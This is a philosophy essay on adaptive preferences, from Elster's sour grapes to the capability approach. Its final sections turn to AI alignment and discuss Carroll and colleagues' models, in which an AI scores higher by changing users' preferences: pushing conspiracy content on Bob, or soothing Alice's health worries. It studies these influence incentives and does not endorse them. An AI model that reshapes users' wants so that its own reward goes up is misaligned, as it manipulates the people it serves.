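# Adaptive preferences and whether AI alignment should count preferences that AI has shaped

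## Elster's argument about sour grapes

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because other options are, or seem, out of reach. For example, someone who cannot afford a house may come to prefer renting. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave such preferences their standard name in *Sour Grapes* (1983), and argued that they are a poor basis for deciding what people should get.

Elster's argument bears on preference satisfaction, the view that a person's life, or a society, goes better to the extent that people get what they prefer. Under the definition in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, a woman's preference that her brother recover is satisfied if he recovers, even if she never hears of it and feels no satisfaction. Preferences are also central to value learning, an approach in AI research in which developers train an AI to infer what people want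 from their choices or feedback and then to act on it. Preference satisfaction and value learning may both give a preference the same weight regardless of what caused it, an assumption Elster attacked.

### The fox and the question to utilitarians

La Fontaine's hungry fox wants some ripe grapes but cannot reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. La Fontaine asks whether that was not better than complaining. Elster took the story as a problem for anyone who judges justice by whether people's wants are satisfied. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, a utilitarian sees no loss in keeping them from him. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he would never get them, which makes it hard to justify the arrangement by his preferences. In the chapter's first version, *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982), Elster raised this problem for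 every variety of utilitarianism, whether it judges acts or rules, considers total or average satisfaction, and uses rankings or measured amounts.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty. A farmer has one bunch of grapes, which he can leave for a fox or a crow. On Monday, before the fox has tried to reach the grapes, he rates them at 10 and going without at 0. The crow rates them at 4. A farmer who maximises total satisfaction would give them to the fox, who would lose 10 by going without. By Wednesday the fox has jumped and failed, and he now rates the grapes at 0 too. The farmer would now give them to the crow, and by the fox's new ratings the fox would lose nothing. The grapes are as good as they were. The fox has only discovered that he cannot reach them, and that discovery is now the farmer's reason for not giving them to him.

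Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, traced the problem to an assumption of social choice theory, the formal study of how to combine many people's rankings into one. The theory takes the set of options open to people (S) and their rankings of those options (R) as separate inputs and works out which member of S to choose. If R in fact depends on S, so that the real input is R(S), then whoever fixes S has already influenced the result by shaping people's rankings.

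In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton separates two complaints that are mixed together in Elster's argument. The first is that utilitarianism gives no guidance if wants adapt without limit, because the fox will soon have what he wants whether or not he gets the grapes. The second is an intuition that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he adjusts to going without them. The first complaint has full force only if adaptation is unlimited, and most people's wants for food or company do not adapt that much. The second applies to ordinary cases, but a convinced preference utilitarian can simply deny the intuition.

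The fable is also a slightly bad example of adaptive preference. As Holton points out, the grapes are not sour, so the fox is mistaken about them. He would have made no mistake if he had simply stopped wanting them, or had formed a wish not to eat them. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, likewise distinguishes an animal that changes his desires to fit reality as he understands it from one that changes his understanding of reality to fit his desires. According to *The Politics of Sour Grapes* (2013), Elster conceded that versions of the fable are ambiguous and that one sometimes cannot tell adaptation from rationalization.

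Most preference theorists readily discount wants that rest on false beliefs, so a fox who wrongly thinks the grapes are sour is the easier case for them. They can tell him the grapes are ripe and ask again whether he wants them. But a fox who knows the grapes are ripe and no longer wants them has no false belief to correct. If Elster has found a new problem for preference satisfaction, it must lie in this second case.

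### What sour grapes is not

Many preferences depend on what was available, and Elster did not object to all of them. A man might come to love opera only because an opera house opened nearby. But he has learned something about opera, and his taste would probably survive a move to a town without an opera house. The fox's distaste for the grapes is less stable. In Elster's examples, as Breakey reads them, the change reverses quickly once the thing comes within reach. It happens through habit, lowers people's opinion of what they can't have more than it raises their opinion of what they can, and tends to produce more scorn than the situation calls for.

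Addiction also differs from sour grapes, because an addict craves something after having it, while the fox dislikes the grapes because he can't have them. Elster also described counter-adaptive preferences, in which people want something more because it is out of reach. His example is a man who wants to be in Paris whenever he is in London and in London whenever he is in Paris. Such preferences are awkward for utilitarians too, because people stop wanting the thing once they get it.

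Precommitment reverses the direction of influence, because a person's preferences shape their options. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he knows what he wants and expects to be tempted. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, finds this contrast clear in principle but hard to apply. A soldier who asks to be posted to the front restricts his own options, as Ulysses does, by cutting off his retreat. But he may also hope that the fighting will make him braver, in which case he is deliberately using his situation to change his preferences.

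Elster was cautious about attributing adaptive preferences to manipulation by other people. Rulers benefit from contented subjects, but he warned against assuming that "resignation generally is induced by those who benefit from it". In *Power*, the sociologist Steven Lukes (2021) quotes this remark to dispute it. He agrees that a charge of manipulation needs evidence, but sees no reason why manipulation could not produce adaptive preferences. He thinks Elster was too taken with the idea that some states of mind cannot be produced deliberately. Lukes adds that power can shape desires without anyone intending it, and that feedback may lead subjects' attitudes to serve their rulers. Elster and Lukes disagree mostly about how often the powerful cause the resignation of the weak, which leaves open how much weight to give a preference that someone did deliberately instill.

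Elster most needed to distinguish sour grapes from character planning, his name for deliberately shaping one's wants to fit one's possibilities. Stoics and Buddhists recommend it, and he thought that a person could do it freely. In one of the chapter's epigraphs, the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm says that the fox's remark would be good Buddhism if he had not reached it through an illusion about the grapes. Elster wrote that the planner can fit his wants to his options exactly, and that he tends to raise his opinion of what he can have, whereas the fox lowers his opinion of what he cannot have. Elster did not think people could do much of this. In his preface he admits that he was once too enthusiastic about choosing one's character, and he sees hubris in the idea of being master of one's soul. Still, if character planning is respectable and sour grapes is not, he has to explain the difference,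 because in both cases a person ends up not wanting what he cannot get.

### The Industrial Revolution

Elster's main historical test was the old debate over whether industrialization left English people better or worse off. Mongin sets out its structure. Let x be life before industry, y the industrial society that came about, and z a fairer industrial society that did not. Elster supposed that people living in y judge it partly by comparison with z, and so think less of it. The ratings below are invented.

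| Who is rating | x: before industry | y: industry as it was | z: fairer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People before | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| People after | 2 | 4 | 9 |

People lived in situation x and rated it 5, and afterwards they lived in situation y and rated it 4. A utilitarian who compares these ratings has to call the change a loss, even though the people in y would not have gone back to x. A utilitarian who uses only rankings gets no verdict, since each generation prefers its own situation. Elster thought both overlooked that the people in x wanted nothing better than what they had, while the people in y did. Their frustration is some evidence that they had stopped adjusting their wants to fit their options, and he counted that as a gain even though they were less satisfied.

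The political philosopher Brian Barry, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books in 1983, asked who is supposed to be comparing what in Elster's example, since hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850. He also noted that Elster measured satisfaction by the absence of unsatisfied wants. If we count satisfied wants instead, a person with more wants can count as more satisfied even if some of them go unmet, with no appeal to anything beyond satisfaction. This reply seems right, though limited, and it weakens the example as a refutation of utilitarianism in general.

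Mongin's objections concern how the example is set up. People before industry could rate y only if they had a premonition of the society to come. Elster also presents the change in preferences as a step towards autonomy, but his own tests for autonomous wants conflict on this case. The later generation passes one test because its favourite option, z, is outside what it can have. The change fails another test, which Elster offered tentatively and which rules out reversing a strict ranking of two options, because in the table people ranked x above y before industry and y above x after.

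### Autonomy as a remainder

On Elster's account, the fox's preference is flawed because it is not autonomous. He admitted that he could say little about what autonomy means. In *The Market and the Forum*, he wrote that autonomy is to desires what good judgment is to beliefs. We can recognize that some people weigh scattered evidence sensibly without having a formula for what they do. Autonomous preferences would then be those that no irrelevant causal process has shaped, which Elster called "a singularly unhelpful explanation". To improve on it, he listed some irrelevant processes: adaptation, counter-adaptation, conformity, anti-conformity, the obsession with novelty and the unreasonable resistance to it. In each, he wrote, the source of the change lies outside the person.

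Deliberate manipulation is not among them. Yet if an outside source makes a preference suspect, a want that another person planted looks at least as bad as one that formed because something else was out of reach. Elster's reluctance to explain resignation by manipulation is therefore little reason to exempt manipulated wants from his objection.

*Sour Grapes* also uses its list of the bad mechanisms that produce wants to describe autonomy, which it treats as a "mere residual", whatever is left after those wants are removed. Barry thought it sensible to begin with the failures, since irrationality is easier to spot than rationality, but he asked why adaptation counts as one. All desires have causes, and most people lose their taste for what they cannot get. Barry could not find where Elster explains why this is irrational rather than "non-rational but fortunate". The fox can fairly be called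 irrational because he talks himself into a falsehood. But a typical English worker of 1850, who liked knick-knacks more and poaching less than his great-grandfather had, has not deceived himself about anything.

### Colburn's repair

In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, the philosopher Ben Colburn (2011) agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but thinks Elster failed to justify that conclusion and tries to supply the missing justification. His first objection is that Elster's argument is circular. Elster tells readers to find out what autonomy is by removing the bad mechanisms and looking at what is left, but they already need some idea of autonomy to know that adaptation is one of those mechanisms.

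Colburn then examines how Elster tried to separate sour grapes from character planning. Elster sometimes called adaptation a "purely causal process", but the new wants of people who plan their characters also have causes, unless planners escape the causal order altogether, which Elster never argued. Elster also wrote that adaptation happens behind the person's back, but most wants form that way. Nobody consciously cultivates the wish for supper or sleep, and a notion of autonomy that excluded such wishes would be very strict.

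That leaves a third proposal, that drives shape the fox's wants, while meta-preferences (preferences about which preferences to have) shape the planner's. Colburn takes this more seriously because it connects Elster's account with an established theory of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin, building on Harry Frankfurt, held that people are autonomous when they can reflect on their immediate desires and accept or change them in light of higher-order ones. Adaptation would then be bad when the person, on reflection, would disown the resulting preference.

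Colburn counters this with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband to an oppressive degree. She has a strong desire not to wash the dishes, and a strong higher-order wish not to have such disobedient desires. On Dworkin's theory, the higher-order wish should take priority, and she becomes more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance. Friedman's intuition, which Colburn shares, is that the reluctance is more her own than the wish to be obedient. Colburn also uses the example to show that shaping by meta-preferences need not be conscious, since the wish to be obedient may suppress the reluctance without her noticing. Friedman's case damages any view that relies on reflection to correct a person's wants, because the standards a person reflects with come from the same upbringing as the wants.

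Colburn's own proposal starts from a fuller idea of autonomy, on which people decide for themselves what is worth pursuing. Covert influence defeats this kind of autonomy. A preference is covertly influenced when the person is necessarily unaware of what explains it, meaning that the cause would stop explaining the preference if she knew of it. Blood sugar does not influence a hungry woman covertly in this sense, because even if she wasn't thinking about it and someone told her, she would still want supper for the same reason as before.

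Colburn compares the fox's case to subliminal advertising, drawing on Roger Crisp's 1987 article about persuasive advertising. Suppose a cinema flashes a picture of ice cream between frames, too briefly for anyone to notice, with a hint that eating it brings power over others. A man in the audience leaves wanting that brand. If someone shows him the link, he will find it laughable. He may still want ice cream, but he will need some other reason, because this one works only while he is unaware of it. Similarly, the fox cannot go on believing the grapes are sour once he knows that he believes it because he can't reach them. The character planner, by contrast, can say exactly why he gave up wanting something without being disturbed by the explanation. Colburn allows in a footnote that the planner may even hire an expert in covert techniques to change his desires, provided that the decision to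 hire the expert was open.

Colburn's account improves on the residual definition and gives Barry a partial answer, that adaptation is worse than merely non-rational because it depends on the person's ignorance of how it works. Colburn holds that adaptation is always covert, which is plausible for the fox with the false belief. But the fox who has simply stopped caring could perhaps learn how this happened and still not care, in which case the influence on him was unnoticed but not covert in Colburn's sense. How many adapted preferences would survive such a disclosure is a psychological question that the definition cannot settle.

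Another difficulty is self-abnegation, in which someone with drastically reduced options consciously sets about getting rid of the desires that make her unhappy. The philosopher David Zimmerman worried that Elster could not distinguish this from character planning. She knows what she is doing and why, so no covert influence is involved. Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for a preference to be independent, and leaves open whether it is sufficient.

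## Sen, Nussbaum and the defenders of adapted preferences

The economist Amartya Sen worried about what follows when a poor woman stops wanting what she cannot get, and governments and economists then treat her contentment as a measure of how well she lives. Unlike Elster, he did not need to find fault with her.

### Sen on small mercies

Sen argues that people who have little and expect no better adapt to their circumstances in order to survive. The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash (2007), in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics*, thinks this need to survive is part of what separates Sen's argument from Elster's. Qizilbash quotes a passage in which Sen says that the hopeless beggar, the landless labourer and the dominated housewife "may all take pleasures in small mercies" and suppress intense suffering to go on living. An economist who measures their welfare by their happiness,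 or by how many of their desires they fulfil, will therefore underestimate their deprivation.

Suppose a clerk who has just lost his job and a labourer who has always been poor both live on one meal a day. The clerk rates his life at 2 out of 10, and the labourer rates hers at 6. A second daily meal would bring either of them to 7. An aid worker who wants to produce the most satisfaction will give the meal to the clerk, who would gain 5 points while the labourer would gain 1. An aid worker who wants to help whoever is least satisfied will do the same. But the labourer is just as short of food as the clerk, and has been for much longer.

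Sen concluded that judgements about justice should be based on capability, a person's real opportunities to do or be something, such as being well fed or educated. He called what a person actually does and is her functionings. Her capability is the range of combinations of functionings she can choose from. Someone fasting and someone starving may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten more. The clerk and the labourer both lack the capability to be well fed, however they rate their lives.

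Adaptation alone does not establish that conclusion. An economist who distrusts satisfaction could measure income or calories instead of capability. Sen also wrote of people suppressing their suffering, which suggests that they still suffer, and a utilitarian could respond by looking for a better way to detect it. But even if the labourer really has stopped minding her hunger, Sen would count her as deprived, because he thought that being well fed matters whether or not a person minds, a view that adaptation illustrates but does not prove.

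Qizilbash finds it misleading to credit Sen with a theory of adaptive preferences, as many writers do, because Sen usually made no claim about preferences in these discussions. Qizilbash gives the example of a rich man who, after the woman he loves rejects him, decides that she was never so beautiful and that he prefers someone likelier to accept him. This is sour grapes, so it fits Elster's theory, but it doesn't fit Sen's because the man has plenty of other opportunities in life. Sen's argument does cover a housewife who learns to live with her husband's dominance, even if she never reverses a preference. Sen doesn't have to call her irrational, since making the best of a bad life may be sensible. An observer would still be wrong to conclude that her life is good.

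### Nussbaum's women

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's version of the capability approach is built around a list of central capabilities that she thinks every government should secure for its citizens. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, acknowledges that the list includes things many women have not wanted for themselves. She therefore has to explain why their preferences should not determine what belongs on it.

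Her explanation draws on conversations with women in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not protest, and seemed to Nussbaum to have no sense of herself as a person with rights. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her. In Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met women who were severely malnourished and whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government.

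These cases fit the fable poorly because the fox wanted the grapes before he gave them up, whereas a woman who has never known electricity may never have wanted it. Nussbaum thinks such lifelong habituation can be as troubling as losing a desire one once had. She also thinks some adaptation is harmless. *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* (Terlazzo, 2014) recounts her example of a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird and so avoids a lifetime of frustration.

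The child and the women have both fitted their wants to what they can have. Nussbaum argues that we need "a substantive theory of justice and central goods" to explain why only the women's adjustment is a problem. Under such a theory, people would have a claim to clean water but not to wings. Defenders of Elster could reply that the child passes Colburn's test, because he knows why he gave up flying and does not mind knowing. But a woman in Andhra Pradesh might pass it too. She could say that she doesn't miss electricity because she has never had it, and still not miss it. If her lack of electricity is still an injustice, something other than the history of her preference has to explain why.

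### What the women wanted all along

In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, H. E. Baber (2017) argues that Nussbaum has misread her own cases. Nussbaum treats desire as a feeling, such as a craving, that causes frustration when unmet. Baber defines a preference as a disposition to choose. A woman prefers x to y if she would choose x over y after due deliberation and with all the relevant information. By this definition, she can prefer clean water without craving it or even knowing that she prefers it.

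Baber reconstructs Jayamma's ranking as a better job first, her present job without outrage second, and her present job with outrage last. She has good evidence that she won't get a better job, since other women like her don't. By not brooding she gets the best outcome within her reach. Vasanti would most like a home without beatings, but prefers a home with occasional beatings to destitution. She believed, reasonably but wrongly, that the last two were her only choices. Her family took her back when she left her husband, and she chose that option once it was open to her, because she had never wanted the abuse.

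The same reasoning gives utilitarians an answer to Elster. Baber compares the fox to herself on a diet. She has stopped craving cheese and walks past the cheese counter out of habit, but she would eat cheese if it didn't make her gain weight, so a convincing low-calorie Stilton would make her better off. Likewise, the fox jumps for the grapes as soon as they come within reach, which suggests that he preferred them all along. A utilitarian who goes by what the fox would choose, rather than what he says he wants, can count his exclusion from the grapes as a loss.

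This is a strong reply for the women who took better options when they could, but it depends on treating whatever moved them as information. Baber cites World Bank figures on the share of women who said it was all right for a husband to beat his wife. The share fell from 44 to 21 percent in Nigeria between 2003 and 2013, and from 39 to 10 percent in Benin over a similar period. She suspects that many who said yes were reporting the local code of conduct, and that education taught them that other codes exist. She may be right, but education can also change what people care about. The falling percentages fit both explanations, and the women's preferences stayed the same only if Baber's is correct.

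Baber accepts that preferences sometimes change. After the 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm, several hostages defended their captors, and one said her values had changed. Unlike Vasanti, the hostages did not take the chance to escape. Baber thinks such cases are rare among poor women. If so, they are a weak argument for abandoning preference satisfaction in development policy, but a utilitarian still has to decide what to do about someone whose preferences have changed in this way.

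The evidence on how often people adapt is mixed. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, describes Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study. Burchardt found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who had the capability to stay in full-time education did so. David Clark, reviewing development research, found only "limited support for the adaptation argument". Burchardt's finding does not settle the dispute with Baber either, because a poor teenager may leave school after correctly judging that her family needs her wages.

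### If the adaptation is real

Other philosophers defend preferences that really have adapted. Donald Bruckner argues that many of them are fully rational and worth acting on. For example, a pianist who injures her hand might become a teacher and come to prefer teaching to performing. She prefers it partly because she can no longer perform, yet she has as much reason to prepare tomorrow's lesson as a colleague who always wanted to teach. Bruckner starts with a presumption in favour of adaptive preferences because preferences in general respond to people's circumstances and past choices. He separates the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them on reflection.

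Much then depends on what counts as reflection. A moment's thought is too weak a standard, because people can endorse foolish things that way, but few could ever meet a standard that required full information about every alternative. Bruckner concedes that the idea needs more work. Another problem is Marilyn Friedman's example of an obedient wife who would endorse her own obedience.

Dale Dorsey goes further and holds that adaptive preferences are not a special moral category. One way to defend his view is to imagine a suspect preference with nothing else wrong with it. The person has true beliefs, nobody threatens her, and acting on the preference does her no harm. She still has the preference because something else was out of reach, but that is equally true of the pianist. If the preference does rest on ignorance or fear, that is the reason to discount it, and it would be the same reason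 if the preference were not adaptive.

This challenge damages Elster's view more than Sen's, because Elster's objection to the fox's preference depends on how the preference formed. Sen can agree that the labourer has every reason to enjoy her small mercies and still warn economists not to compare her satisfaction with the clerk's.

### Khader's definition

Serene Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preference because she wants development organizations to be able to question preferences that harm the people who hold them. According to a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she does not think such preferences have to be irrational or unconscious. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and might change once the person examines it and experiences better conditions. Khader avoids saying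 that the bad conditions cause the preference because she does not want to portray poor women as mere victims.

In another version of the definition, which Robeyns quotes, the final condition is that the person would not have formed the preference under good conditions. This can change which preferences count as adaptive. For example, a woman who came to want very little only because she was poor may still want very little after decades of comfort and reflection. Her preference is adaptive under this version because she would not have formed it in better conditions, but it is not adaptive under the other version, which requires that she might now give it up.

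Khader shares Baber's worry that outsiders see adaptive preferences where there are none. Aid workers may assume that a woman making the best of a bad situation is getting what she wants. They may also miss a forced trade-off, as in Khader's example of a woman who risks HIV rather than anger her husband, because she depends on him for income and physical security. And they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

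Khader also rejects the view that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy. She argues that this view blames their attitudes for a problem that deprivation creates, and that it encourages aid workers to tell people to abandon their values. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic objects that Khader infers what is true from what would be good to do. Telling women that they lack autonomy might be disrespectful and unhelpful even if they did lack it. The objection is sound, but Khader's definition does not depend on this argument, because a preference can conflict with flourishing whether or not the person formed it autonomously.

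In *Adaptive Preferences*, Chakrabarty, Feiertag, McCallion and colleagues (2023) tested how non-philosophers judge such cases. They gave people a story about a woman who endures domestic violence, varied its cultural setting, and asked about her attitudes, the right course of action and who was to blame. Respondents often thought the woman had adapted, and tended to see her attitudes as rational, free and a reflection of her identity. They also showed some tendency to blame her. Answers varied with respondents' gender and political orientation, but not with the cultural setting.

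These results count against any philosopher who thinks it is common sense that a woman who accepts abuse must be irrational or unfree. We can't infer from them whether women in violent marriages are free, because the respondents were judging a character in a story. Respondents also tended to blame her, which is a reason not to treat their judgments as a moral guide. Perhaps people who think a woman stayed freely find it easier to hold her responsible for what happened, though they could also blame her for other reasons.

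### Paternalism

Anyone who discounts people's preferences for their own good can be accused of paternalism. Some theorists respond to adaptation by counting only desires that meet a stricter standard, such as being informed or rational. Qizilbash's later work, *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism*, warns that this makes the danger worse, because a government may feel free to override more of people's actual desires as the standard gets stricter.

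Nussbaum replies, as Sen does, that governments should aim at capability and leave functioning to the individual. A government can open a school for adults without making anyone attend. Terlazzo agrees that this protects people from coercion, and so respects their ability to live by their own convictions. But she thinks respecting people also means recognizing that their preferences may be valuable even when they conflict with the list. Suppose a nun has given up all her property, and control over property is on the list. Nobody forces her to own anything, but her government officially regards her as rejecting something central to a human life.

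Terlazzo notes that Nussbaum never explicitly defines adaptive preference. On a broad reading of her early work, any failure to value the items on her list would count, including the nun's. But Nussbaum's examples suggest a narrower definition, because they all involve people deprived by injustice. Under that definition, the preference of a nun who grew up in comfort would not count as adaptive, though that of a nun who took her vows to escape poverty might.

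Leaving people free to decline also creates a difficulty for the capability approach. Robeyns points out that a woman may have a real opportunity to study but turn it down because she has learned to think that education is not for people like her. A government that looks only at capabilities will take her refusal for a free choice and see nothing wrong. Sen's appeal to democratic deliberation faces a similar problem, since a group that has grown up with low aspirations may leave important capabilities off its list.

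Khader argues that aid workers should begin with a vague, minimal idea of flourishing and work out the details with the people concerned. She thinks this also answers the charge of cultural imperialism, because people from different cultures can agree on the minimum. The method works well if people want to flourish once they have talked it over. Khader admits that some do not, and calls these the difficult cases for her theory.

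### History, content or neither

These disagreements matter less in practice than one might expect, because Baber, Nussbaum and Khader all want poor women to have better options. They disagree about a woman who is offered a better option, understands it and still refuses it. Suppose a health visitor comes to a village in Andhra Pradesh and a sick woman, after hearing exactly what treatment would involve, says she doesn't want it.

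Elster and Colburn would ask how she came to refuse. If she refuses only because of an influence that would stop affecting her once she understood it, they have grounds to discount the refusal. If she knows that a lifetime without doctors has taught her to do without them, and is content with that, her refusal passes Colburn's test. Nussbaum and Khader would look mainly at what she wants. They can say that the refusal is bad for her even if no hidden influence produced it, but they have to defend an idea of flourishing that she may not share. Khader also considers the conditions in which the preference formed, so she would judge the same refusal differently if it came from a wealthy woman.

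Dorsey holds that adaptation alone does not discredit a preference. Bruckner would respect the woman's refusal if she endorses it on reflection, and Baber would respect it if she would choose it with all the relevant information. None of the three needs a list of goods or a theory of which causes corrupt a preference. But if deprivation has changed what the woman wants so thoroughly that neither reflection nor information would change it back, they have to count her refusal like anyone else's.

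## The case against counting AI-shaped preferences

Suppose a video service starts showing a man clips about luxury watches, which he had no interest in. After a few months, he enjoys the clips every evening and wants a watch of his own. This is an AI-shaped preference, one that a person would not have, or not as strongly, without an AI system's influence. Elster's argument about the fox helps to explain why it is a poor defence for the company to say, even truthfully, that the man is getting what he wants.

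### What carries over from the fox

One premise of Elster's argument is that a want cannot justify an outcome if the same process produced both. The man's taste for watch clips can't justify the months of clips that gave him the taste, just as the fox's distaste for the grapes can't justify keeping them out of its reach. If the service had shown him fishing instead, he might now be equally happy with fishing, so his satisfaction doesn't show which was better for him.

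Much of the rest of the fable does not apply to preferences shaped by AI. The fox adapts by himself to a fixed limit, and nobody in the story gains from the change. Training can lead an AI to change people's wants because the changes raise its score, which is closer to the manipulation that Elster left off his list. An AI can also change what people want when nothing is out of reach. The man could have watched other clips all along, so his preference is not adaptive, and he need not be deprived like Sen's labourer. Colburn's test for covert influence would catch only some cases like his, because the man might go on liking watches even after someone explained where his interest came from.

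The premise also proves less than it may seem to, because a new preference may deserve respect even if it cannot justify the influence that created it. If piano lessons make a child love the piano, that love can't justify the lessons by itself, though the value of music might. But the child now has a good reason to keep playing, just as Bruckner's injured pianist has a good reason to keep teaching.

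### Two warnings about learning from preferences

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues against aligning AI with revealed preferences, the ones people show by what they choose. He objects that people choose things that harm them, that they have preferences about how others should live, and that they have adaptive preferences, which adjust to their circumstances. On this last point, he quotes Sen on people whose misfortunes have reconciled them to having little, and warns that an AI that responds to preferences alone may act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination.

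This is Sen's argument with an AI in place of the economist, and it concerns adaptation that happened before the AI was involved. But an AI that takes such preferences at face value can also add to the problem. For example, a job-matching system might learn that women like Jayamma, Nussbaum's brick worker, rarely apply for better jobs, and stop showing them any, which would help keep their expectations low.

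The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a system rewarded for satisfying people's future preferences can score well by making those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, illustrates the problem with a woman named Alice. She asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Her developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, eating fast food without guilt.

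### Bob and the conspiracy content

Developers usually represent what a person wants with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and assume this function stays the same. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, a person can be in different cognitive states, each with its own reward function, and an AI's actions can move the person from one state to another. A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, because current methods for learning what people want cannot cleanly separate them.

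At each step in their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. His two reward functions are as follows.

| Who is rating | AI shows conspiracy content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original preferences | −100 | +10 |
| Bob with his altered preferences | +100 | −100 |

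Each version of Bob rates every step, including those when he would be the other version. Original Bob would rate ten steps of conspiracy content at −1,000, and altered Bob would rate them at +1,000. Since no strategy is best by both sets of preferences, the AI's designer has to decide which preferences to use.

Scoring each step by the preferences Bob has at that step seems fair. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time objective. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob still has his original preferences. By the second step he is a conspiracy theorist, and every further exposure scores +100.

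| Steps counted | Always show the content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence therefore scores more in total than doing nothing whenever the horizon, or number of steps counted, is above two. The first exposure scores 110 points less than doing nothing, and each later step scores 90 points more.

All of those later gains come from preferences that the first exposure created. Outside a training objective, one could say that it was wrong to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist but that he may now watch what he likes. Under the real-time objective, one cannot separate these judgments, because the points for serving the altered Bob make it worthwhile to alter him. This is a reason to leave AI-shaped preferences out of the training score even if there is nothing wrong with them and they deserve respect once they exist.

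Bob, like the fox who thinks the grapes are sour, is an easy case for preference theorists because his new preferences presumably rest on false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues themselves find it strange to count a mere change of belief as a change in the reward function. The man who likes watches is a harder case because he may have no false beliefs to correct.

Their model also gives a reason not to reject every AI-shaped preference. Diana is tired and on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100, but once energized she rates it at +100, the same numbers as Bob's. Yet many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy content would want the trainer to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so if it protects Bob by ignoring his altered preferences, it will also ignore Diana's enthusiasm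 for exercise.

### When influence pays

Carroll and colleagues define an objective as creating an influence incentive if every best strategy under it changes the person's preferences. They measure the change against an inaction baseline, which is how the preferences would develop if the AI did nothing. Their definition includes side effects, so the AI does not have to aim at the change.

Their Theorem 1 generalises the investment in Bob's case. It concerns a person with two possible reward functions, in a setting with finitely many states and no chance events. The AI can irreversibly switch the person from the first reward function to the second. (Bob falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the AI stops.) Suppose that after the switch the AI could earn a higher long-run average score per step, judged by the new preferences, than it could ever earn without the switch, judged by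 the old ones. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every best strategy under the real-time objective causes the switch, because the AI loses points on the switch only once but gains at every later step. If the switch loses 1,000 points and then adds one point per step, the AI makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

The theorem adds up points from two versions of a person as if they were on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues give another example in which this goes badly wrong. The original person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the altered person rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both would rather the AI did nothing. But under the real-time objective, the AI does best by choosing influence at every step except the last, because the altered person gives everything a higher score. Over three steps, inaction scores 15 points, while two steps of influence followed by one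 of inaction score 45.

Higher scores from an altered person may not mean that the person is happier. In practice the scores would come from ratings or behaviour, and the person may only have become more generous with them. A utilitarian could defend the alteration by saying that making people happier is good, but that defence would be fair only if the scores measured happiness.

Developers could try to remove the incentive by counting fewer steps. This works for Bob at a horizon of two, but not for clickbait, which wins a click immediately and loses the user's trust later. A longer horizon includes that loss in the score, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives an AI time to influence users in slower ways, such as by encouraging addiction.

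Another option is to judge every step by the preferences the person has at the end. This final-preference objective is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight. For Bob, however, it favors influencing him even at a horizon of one. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates that exposure at +100, whereas doing nothing would have earned only 10. The objective ignores the −100 he originally assigned to the exposure.

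The philosopher Richard Pettigrew made a similar point about nudges, small interventions meant to steer people's decisions. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. Pettigrew replied that this judgment can mislead if the nudge changed the preferences behind it. His reply is close to Elster's argument, but Carroll and colleagues do not connect the two. They discuss Pettigrew in their survey of philosophy without mentioning Elster or Bruckner. They cite Elster's *Sour Grapes* briefly in a survey of economics, and Bruckner only in a footnote on whether it is irrational to have changing preferences. Their case against final preferences is based on the incentives these create, so it does not depend on a theory of autonomy.

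### From the model to real systems

Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these objectives. Some developers train recommender systems to maximise clicks or other engagement over many steps. Each click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so this training resembles the real-time objective. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished responses, then train the chatbot to produce the kind those people prefer. The raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them, so this method resembles the final-preference objective.

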